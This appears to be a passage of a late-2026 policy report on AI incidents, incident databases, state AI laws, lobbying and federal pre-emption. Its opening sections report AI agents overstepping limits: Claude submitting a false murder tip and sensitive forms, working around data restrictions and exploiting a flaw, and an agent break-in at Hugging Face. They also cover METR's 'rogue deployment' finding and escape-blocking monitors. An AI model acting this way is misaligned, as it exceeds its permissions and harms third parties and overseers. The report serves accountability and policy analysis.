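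In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude had submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data and exploited a basic software flaw. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies, but didn't publicly name the organisations. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

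Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website. The form suggested that the sender might have information about an unsolved murder. It went into the site's spam and never reached the police, so the immediate harm was small.

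The delay was more serious. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes their anger at not having been told for months. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent much of that time investigating a false lead. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the police did not know that an AI system had contacted them, so they depended entirely on Anthropic to discover the tip and tell them.

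### What the public databases count

Two public databases collect reports of AI incidents across many companies. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, lists events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify incidents in news coverage. It separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where harm could plausibly occur.

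Both databases over-represent events that journalists hear about and find interesting. A celebrity deepfake is likely to make the news, but a person whose loan application was wrongly rejected may never learn that AI was involved. The false murder tip could not have appeared in either database until Anthropic revealed it. Incidents are also awkward to count, because an attack by 700 agents and a single faulty chatbot answer can each be recorded as one.

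According to Stanford University's AI Index, the AI Incident Database recorded 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, an increase of 56%. This count depends on how much people use AI, how often it causes harm and how much of that harm gets reported, so the increase doesn't mean that AI became 56% more dangerous.

Suppose people use an AI system a billion times in one year, it causes harm ten times per million uses, and 1% of the cases are reported. The incident database gains 100 incidents. The next year, people use the system four times as often, the rate of harm halves, and 3% of cases are reported because reporting has improved. The database gains 600 incidents, although the total harm has only doubled and each use has become safer.

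Tests with a known number of attempts are better than incident databases for measuring risk. AISI's result of 9 in 43 gives a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. That rate applies only to one model in one kind of test, but researchers could run the same test on another model and compare the results. The databases are more useful for discovering what kinds of failure happen. A city about to buy a chatbot, for example, can look up how other cities' chatbots went wrong.

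### Whether the incidents worked as warning shots

OpenAI and Amodei both call the Hugging Face incident a warning shot. To judge whether institutions heeded it, we have to separate the changes it caused from those that were already coming. The evidence that it caused a change is strongest when the people who made the change cite the incident and the change addresses something that went wrong.

| Change | Evidence of a link to the 2026 incidents | Strength |
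|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wider monitoring and stricter isolation of tests | OpenAI cites the incident, along with the capabilities of its next model | Strong |
| Anthropic's search of past tests | It followed OpenAI's announcement | Strong |
| Less live internet access in tests at Anthropic and AISI | Both had incidents that involved it | Fairly strong |
| Senate and state inquiries | Officials cite the Hugging Face breach | Strong |
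| Amodei's pacing plan | He cites the incident, but his main reason is faster AI progress | Moderate |
| METR's access to companies' internal models | METR had such access before July | Weak |
| State deadlines for reporting serious incidents | California and New York had already passed their laws | None |

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge or permission. OpenAI still ran its July tests without monitoring the models' reasoning. The break-in changed company practice more than METR's forecast had, which fits the tentative result from Engagious' focus groups.

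The companies could change their own tests within weeks, and some of those changes delayed their work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and by late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. These are improvements, but the companies made them voluntarily and could weaken them when competition intensifies.

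Changes in federal law require more agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. ABC News notes that Congress did little with a bipartisan group's 2024 recommendations on AI, and that even narrow attempts to regulate technology have repeatedly failed. The incident gave supporters of regulation a concrete example but didn't settle their disagreement over whether to ban, pause or inspect AI development.

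The most obvious gap is the lack of an investigator with powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board. Such an investigator could require companies to preserve transcripts after a serious incident. It could also interview managers as well as researchers, and publish its conclusions without the company's permission. In 2026, state officials had to write to OpenAI about keeping the records, and the independent researchers could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

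## The record of lawmaking on present harms and catastrophic risks

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, so the states have done most of America's lawmaking on the subject. Critics often complain that lawmakers focus on present harms, meaning injuries AI already causes to identifiable people, and neglect catastrophes that have not happened yet. It is much easier to check whether legislatures pass more laws about present harms than to show that those laws come at the expense of laws about catastrophe.

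### Counting the laws

Trackers of state AI legislation give very different totals. The firm MultiState, which counts every AI-related bill, found 1,208 bills and 144 new laws in 2025 (*How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*). Of those laws, 67 restricted deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video.

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted only 210 bills because it was limited to those most likely to affect companies. It left out bills that mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and subjects such as elections, which removed many deepfake bills. It sorted the rest by main subject. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts enacted laws. Its *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) found 159 on AI in 2025, and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026)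 found 109 in the first half of 2026.

| Subject | Share of company-related bills, 2025 (Gluck and colleagues) | Laws, 2025 | Laws, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Mostly excluded | 67 (MultiState) | No comparable count |
| Companion chatbots | 3.8% (all chatbots) | 2 (Brennen) | 14 by July 1 (Brennen) |
| Employment, including hiring | 9.6% | No comparable count | No comparable count |
| Frontier models | 2.9% | 2 | 1, signed in July |

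Legislators pass more laws about present harms than about catastrophic risks, but it would take dozens of state deepfake laws to cover the country as well as one or two frontier AI laws do. A deepfake law protects people only in the state that passes it, whereas a frontier AI law in California applies to nearly every leading American developer.

Legislators enacted many chatbot laws mainly because they introduced many chatbot bills. These bills were not much more likely to pass than AI bills in general. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in 2026 and had enacted 14 by July, or at most 14%, compared with 12% of all AI bills in 2025.

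Hiring doesn't fit the complaint. Discrimination by hiring software is a present harm, but Brennen and colleagues found that all of the dozens of "comprehensive" bills against algorithmic discrimination failed in 2025. Colorado had passed such a law in 2024 but greatly narrowed it in 2026. Part of the reason is the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes, and another part is probably that applicants rejected by software rarely find out why.

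California's legislature has passed a bill that would stop employers relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Dismissal is a visible harm, since workers know when they have been fired. Lawmakers seem to prioritise visible harms over hidden ones, whether or not the hidden ones are already happening.

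### Why visible harms produce laws

Identifiable victims have a practical advantage in politics because they or their families can campaign for a law. A dead teenager's mother can testify at a hearing, talk to reporters and come back the next year if the bill fails, while future victims of an engineered pandemic can't. Identifiable victims may also draw more sympathy, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2007 experiment, people gave about twice as much to charity after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions of people. A larger replication in 2023 found no such difference.

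Lawsuits help because they can reveal internal documents and chat logs, and they give journalists a named defendant and a dispute to follow. Courts generally require an actual injury, so it is hard to sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

Elections may push in the same direction, because few politicians want to explain a vote against protecting children. Brennen and colleagues thought the 2026 midterms could lead legislators either to pursue narrow bills that were easy to pass or to introduce more child-safety bills meant mainly for campaign speeches.

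Public attention doesn't last, however. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, only experts worry about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and people expect a quick solution. Their enthusiasm fades as they learn what the solution would cost, and their attention eventually moves to a newer problem. Downs thought that agencies and programmes set up at the peak often keep working after most people have lost interest. This suggests that a burst of attention is most valuable if it leaves an institution behind, though the cycle doesn't predict how long each stage lasts.

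### Companion chatbots, from deaths to statutes

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a companion chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October, and it agreed in January 2026 to settle with the family. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI denied responsibility.

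Legislatures acted before a court had decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths. New York passed a companion-chatbot law in May 2025. California's SB 243 followed on October 13, seven weeks after the Raine lawsuit. It requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and to remind children to take breaks. It also lets injured users sue. But even a very sympathetic cause doesn't guarantee a strong law. Also on October 13, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

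Both parties then took up the issue. Of the 14 states that passed companion-chatbot or similar laws in the first half of 2026, Republicans controlled eight and Democrats six. Most of these laws require warnings and protections against self-harm and sexual content. The parties disagree more about age checks and parental supervision, which Republican bills are more likely to include. In November, New York also banned toys with AI chatbots, according to *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026).

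Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

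More than a dozen states had chatbot laws less than two and a half years after Setzer's death. That is less time than the AI takeoff takes in Davidson's median case, and far less than the response to tobacco took. American legislatures can act fast on AI if the victims are children and the remedy is fairly cheap.

### The three frontier laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all focus on catastrophic risks. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, and then follow it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

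The table draws mostly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
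| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, but New York's law doesn't, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

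#### How they passed

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger California bill that would have let the state sue developers over serious harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how later state bills relied more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of that fight. SB 53 was one of them. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the state senate passed an early version 37 to 0, the assembly approved the final version 59 to 7, and the senate then passed that version 29 to 8.

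New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul took nearly all the time she had to sign it, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* recounts, and negotiated the maximum fines down from $10 million and $30 million. Brennen and colleagues think the Trump administration's attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws prompted several Democratic states to pass stronger ones, including the RAISE Act.

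The Illinois bill had the broadest agreement. It passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Legislators had first accepted amendments that protected companies' confidential information, delayed the main duties by a year and ruled out private lawsuits, as Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports. Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI also supported it after opposing similar bills, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), although other parts of the industry have spent heavily against state AI laws.

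In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Jones (2026) sets out a technology trade association's complaint that inconsistent state laws raise costs and create uncertainty. The complaint is less convincing for frontier laws than for chatbot laws. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three frontier laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements.

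#### What they would miss

The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each would cause $2 billion in damage but not qualify. The laws are therefore a poor fit for accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment.

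These laws might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Under the Illinois definition, loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, a standard lawyers could dispute at length. A short reporting deadline also helps only once a company knows what happened, and OpenAI took nine days to connect the breach to its own models.

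### Whether attention is a fixed quantity

If people can worry about only so much, more concern about chatbots should reduce concern about catastrophe. The best-known experiments tested the opposite effect, whether reading about catastrophe reduces concern about present harms. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which worried them much more to begin with.

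The result suggests that worrying about one kind of harm doesn't much reduce a person's worry about the other. But legislatures have limited time and staff, so they can't give everything high priority the way a survey respondent can. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether stories about existential risk affect funding, expertise and what regulators work on.

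*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticises the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because people who make this claim often don't show that the talk causes the distraction. The claim that attention to present harms distracts from catastrophic risks needs the same scrutiny. To support it, we would want to find legislatures that dropped a bill on frontier AI because they were busy with chatbot legislation.

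The states with frontier AI laws have also legislated on present harms. California enacted SB 53 and its chatbot law two weeks apart. New York passed its chatbot law a month before its legislature approved the RAISE Act, and Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy the year before SB 315. These are large states with active legislatures and Democratic majorities, so they might have passed both kinds of law anyway, but there is no sign that one kind prevented the other.

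Elsewhere, the crowding-out theory is harder to dismiss, because many states passed chatbot laws in 2026 and only Illinois passed a full frontier law. But federal pressure could also explain this. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, while naming child safety as an area states could still regulate. Brennen thinks this may have influenced which laws states passed, though he notes that child safety would probably have attracted attention anyway. If chatbots had been harmless, a Republican legislature that passed a chatbot law might have passed no AI law at all.

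### Whether concrete harms can win support for broader rules

Some campaigners want to use present harms to get people interested in AI regulation generally. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. It notes that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about AI and suicide appeared in August 2025.

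A survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall.

The study made people choose between messages, which shows which ones they prefer but not how much any message changes their behaviour. It didn't follow anyone to see whether they signed a petition. The message about extinction could rank last and still persuade some people. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected their own with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The study came from organisations that want to mobilise the public.

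More importantly, it didn't test whether concern about one problem leads people to support solving another. A parent angry about chatbots may campaign for age checks and stop once they become law. Engagious' focus groups suggest that describing a real incident, such as the Hugging Face break-in, is another way to make catastrophe concrete, though that evidence is also weak.

### Laws that help with both

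One argument against concentrating on present harms is that a committee has few technical experts, and work on chatbot warnings leaves them less time for frontier models. Another is that the resulting laws may give false assurance. Character.AI already reminded users that its characters made everything up when Setzer was using it, so a law requiring such a reminder might satisfy voters without protecting the children most at risk.

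Frontier laws can create false assurance too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. The Illinois audits will be an improvement, but they will mainly check whether a company has followed the law and its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass even if its model is dangerous. Developers will also choose and pay their own auditors, although payment can't depend on the result.

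Defenders of present-harm laws can argue that these laws also help with catastrophic risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms may also make other existential risks worse, in which case reducing them helps directly. The laws also build enforcement capacity, a benefit that is easier to observe. In November, New York's attorney general created a unit that will pursue digital scams and enforce the RAISE Act from January and new protections for children using chatbots from June 2027, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). An investigator who learns to get chat logs from a company in a fraud case could use the same skills after an incident involving a frontier model.

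These benefits depend on the kind of law. A criminal ban on sexual deepfakes may be well worth having, but it gives nobody the power to inspect a frontier model. Age checks and warning labels don't either. The most useful laws for both purposes create skills, evidence or legal powers that don't depend on the type of harm:

- Incident reporting could cover both a chatbot that encourages self-harm and an agent that escapes a test, if the law also included near misses.
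- Whistleblower protection works for an engineer who sees either problem. Connecticut enacted it for frontier developers in 2026 without the rest of the frontier package, so it may be easier to pass alone.
- Independent audits create a profession of people who can examine AI systems. California has considered requiring risk assessments before companies release companion chatbots, which would call for some of the same expertise.
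- Rules against false safety claims apply whether a company misleads parents about a chatbot or the public about a frontier model.

Both kinds of law also need officials to enforce them, and they can build on existing agencies. New York put its frontier oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could use an existing financial-regulation platform to exchange confidential safety reports. But Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the office only got its first full-time employee in September, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. The office would have far more to do under a proposed successor to the act, which StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would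 expand AI oversight* (2026) says would add audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limits on computing power.

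## The economic and political weight of AI firms

An oversight office as small as New York's will find it hard to supervise some of the world's richest companies. Regulatory leverage, a government's practical ability to make AI firms comply with its rules, depends on staffing but also on what the government could lose if a firm leaves, invests less or campaigns against the people who wrote the rules. In a gradual takeoff, those potential losses can grow for years before legislators write the most important rules.

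### How dependence weakens a government

Suppose AI firms and their employees pay 1% of a state's taxes, and legislators think a safety rule has a one in ten chance of driving them away. The expected loss is 0.1% of tax revenue. If AI's share of taxes grows to 10%, the expected loss rises to 1%, even though the threat to leave is no more credible.

Governments also become customers of AI firms. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to American federal agencies for $1 per agency. That was a good deal for taxpayers, but an agency that reorganises its work around a model will be reluctant to suspend the supplier, another example of Collingridge's dilemma.

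Expertise tends to move from governments to companies. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts, one of whom expected industry to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Another said that some government jobs exist only if an outside body pays for them, and that companies can offer to pay. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that policymakers who know they don't understand the technology ask people who do, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

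Threats to relocate are often weaker than they sound, because a company that moves its headquarters still has to follow the rules of any place where it wants to sell. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

Data centres may give governments back some leverage over AI firms. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between governments and foreign investors. A mining company can demand generous terms before it digs, but it can't take the mine elsewhere afterwards, so the government can then ask for more. The owner of a data centre that cost billions of dollars is in a similar position, although it can move the chips and run the same models from another country.

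### The scale of the industry in late 2026

Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) reports that the chipmaker took in $115.8 billion in three months, double its revenue a year earlier. About 93% came from data centres, and $65.3 billion was profit.

AI's contribution to economic growth is harder to measure. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed about two fifths of GDP growth in the first nine months of that year to AI-related investment. Furman's figure doesn't subtract imported chips, and he thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries grow. Both estimates are over a year old,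 but Nvidia's sales suggest that AI investment has grown since.

Few jobs depend directly on this investment so far. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centres accounts for 319,000 jobs above trend, about 0.2% of American employment (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

The stock market depends much more on AI. In late 2025, seven technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms. If their shares fell by 15% and nothing else changed, $100,000 of retirement savings in an S&P 500 index fund would lose about $5,000. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after November's midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

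If the sell-off was a reaction to the election, as Klaassen and colleagues suggest, investors must have thought that Congress could still reduce these companies' profits. A politician might nonetheless conclude from the sell-off that regulating AI endangers voters' savings.

#### Who controls Anthropic

Shareholders can sometimes restrain a company when a government doesn't, but they will have little power over Anthropic. The company filed to sell shares to the public on October 26. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board, and that the seven founders, through a company they own, hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

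The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

This structure should make it easier for Anthropic to delay a profitable model for safety reasons, since investors can't replace the board. It also prevents investors from intervening if the founders and trustees make a dangerous decision, so outside control would have to come from governments, courts or customers.

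### Capture and ordinary lobbying

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, companies can lobby a government, or even help write a good law, without capturing it. A bad law that industry didn't influence isn't capture either.

Lobbying can be useful, for example if a company persuades a legislature to shorten an incident-reporting form because half its questions are repetitive. It starts to look like regulatory capture if the shorter form leaves out the failures the company most wants to hide. The reduction in the RAISE Act's fines would likewise be capture only if industry pressure caused it and it left the public worse off.

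The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because people disagree about what is in the public interest. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to economic competitiveness. Someone who cares most about innovation could see a weak law as a success.

Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. A central AI regulator might protect them from competition while claiming to protect the public.

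### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 about companies' influence on American AI policy, excluding anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees in 15 of them identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, meaning that companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Direct advocacy was identified in 13 interviews and influence over academics in 10. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many were worried about how much influence the companies had.

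Most interviewees also feared rules that were too weak, rather than strict rules designed to keep out competitors. Only four considered donations and gifts an important channel of influence. The large AI campaign groups didn't exist at the time of the study, so it is a better guide to how influence works than to how much of it there is today.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 examples of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and to evade or reinterpret existing law, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Journalists also write more about suspicious meetings than routine ones, so the count, like that in a database of AI incidents, depends on what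 gets reported.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested for a form of capture in which companies overwhelm officials with technical information. It analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as company comments of the same length, and universities cited research about eight times as often as companies did. If companies were using comments to overwhelm officials, theirs should have contained the most evidence.

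This is good evidence against one theory of how companies influence regulators, but it has little bearing on private meetings or campaign money. It also doesn't show whose comments officials listened to. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

### The 2026 midterms

The midterms were the first large test of whether AI companies could turn money into political power. The companies used super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) put the combined spending of the AI and cryptocurrency industries at $250 million. More than two thirds came from crypto, which had used the same approach in 2024.

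The AI money came mainly from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

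| | AI groups | Crypto groups |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $79 million | $170 million |
| Most expensive contest | Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, $21.3 million | Ohio Senate, $64 million |
| Result | Alex Bores lost | Sherrod Brown won, despite the spending against him |

The two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. According to Sledge, $21.3 million of that went to supporting or opposing Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million to support him and Leading the Future just over $8 million to oppose him. Bores's defeat was not a clear victory for opponents of regulation, since his supporters outspent his opponents and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

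AI groups then avoided most of the close races in November. Sledge found a few days before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most they spent on any of these races was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

Most of the money that the crypto and AI industries spent on competitive races backed losers. White counted twelve such races called by the morning after the election, and the industries' side lost nine. They had spent $74.7 million on the nine races they lost and $28.3 million on the three they won. A later breakdown in White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) attributes $69.5 million of unsuccessful general-election spending to crypto groups alone, in competitive races or on underdogs. The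 two counts don't cover exactly the same races, but AI groups clearly accounted for only a small part of the losses.

These results don't show that industry money repels voters. If each of the twelve races had been a coin toss, the industries would have lost nine or more about 7% of the time. The races also weren't independent, because a good year for Democrats hurt Republican candidates everywhere.

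Election results can also understate political influence. The crypto industry's main political network, Fairshake, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive races. The easy victories don't show that it can change a result, but they may make the winners more willing to listen to it. A politician might also avoid proposing a strict law for fear of being targeted as Bores was, and that decision would not appear in voting or spending records.

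The industry still has money to spend. AI groups spent a total of $79 million, which Nvidia takes in about every hour and a half. The groups may also have become harder to track, since Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### Federal pre-emption of state laws

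Leading the Future's main policy goal is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Supporters of pre-emption say that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China (Stan 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Pre-emption would also let companies concentrate on one legislature instead of fifty.

The table draws mostly on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

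| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | The House approves a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules | The Senate removes it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | President Trump orders a task force to sue states and restricts some broadband funding | State laws remain in force unless a court or legislature changes them |
| March 2026 | The White House proposes a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law yet |
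| June 2026 | A draft bill would freeze state laws on AI development for three years | Other House Democrats reject it within hours |
| July 2026 | The FTC proposes a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation | Still a proposal in late November |
| July 2026 | Members of both parties introduce the FRONTIER Act | Under revision |

The June draft came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer groups opposed the draft, although it required twice-yearly audits of leading developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought it did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI.

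*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the narrower FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from that broader one. The act would set national rules for the largest developers, including independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In return, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI.

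Trahan now wants the federal law to be a floor, so that stricter state rules would remain in force. A state could then keep a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident even if the federal deadline were 15 days, whereas a federal ceiling would override the state's deadline. But if a state required reports within 24 hours and covered fewer kinds of incident than the federal law, someone would have to decide which law was more protective.

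Congress is moving slowly on AI legislation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. As of late November, Congress had passed no pre-emption law, and Democrats will take control of both chambers in January.

Attempts to pre-empt state laws can affect those laws even if the attempts fail. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a weaker law in May before any court had ruled. Colorado had already had trouble putting the original law into practice, so the lawsuits weren't the only reason for the change. But a state's laws give it less leverage if it doubts it can afford a long court case to defend them.

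### Firms that ask for regulation

AI firms disagree with one another, and some support rules that would bind them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in Illinois. This is the strongest evidence against simple regulatory capture. Public hostility to AI also limits what even a united industry could achieve. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Critics answer that regulation can protect the companies that ask for it. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors face new costs. Wei and colleagues also note that companies often support AI regulation much less in private than in public.

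A company's self-interest is a reason to examine its proposal carefully, but not enough reason to reject it. In 2009, for example, the tobacco company Philip Morris supported a law that gave the American government power to regulate cigarettes. Rival companies called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would help the best-known brand keep its lead. The law may well have helped Philip Morris, but it also gave regulators powers they had wanted for years.

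The charge of protecting incumbents applies poorly to the three state frontier laws, since most of their duties fall on the largest developers and spare small ones. It would apply better to a rule that limited who could train frontier models, because today's leaders would then face fewer new rivals.

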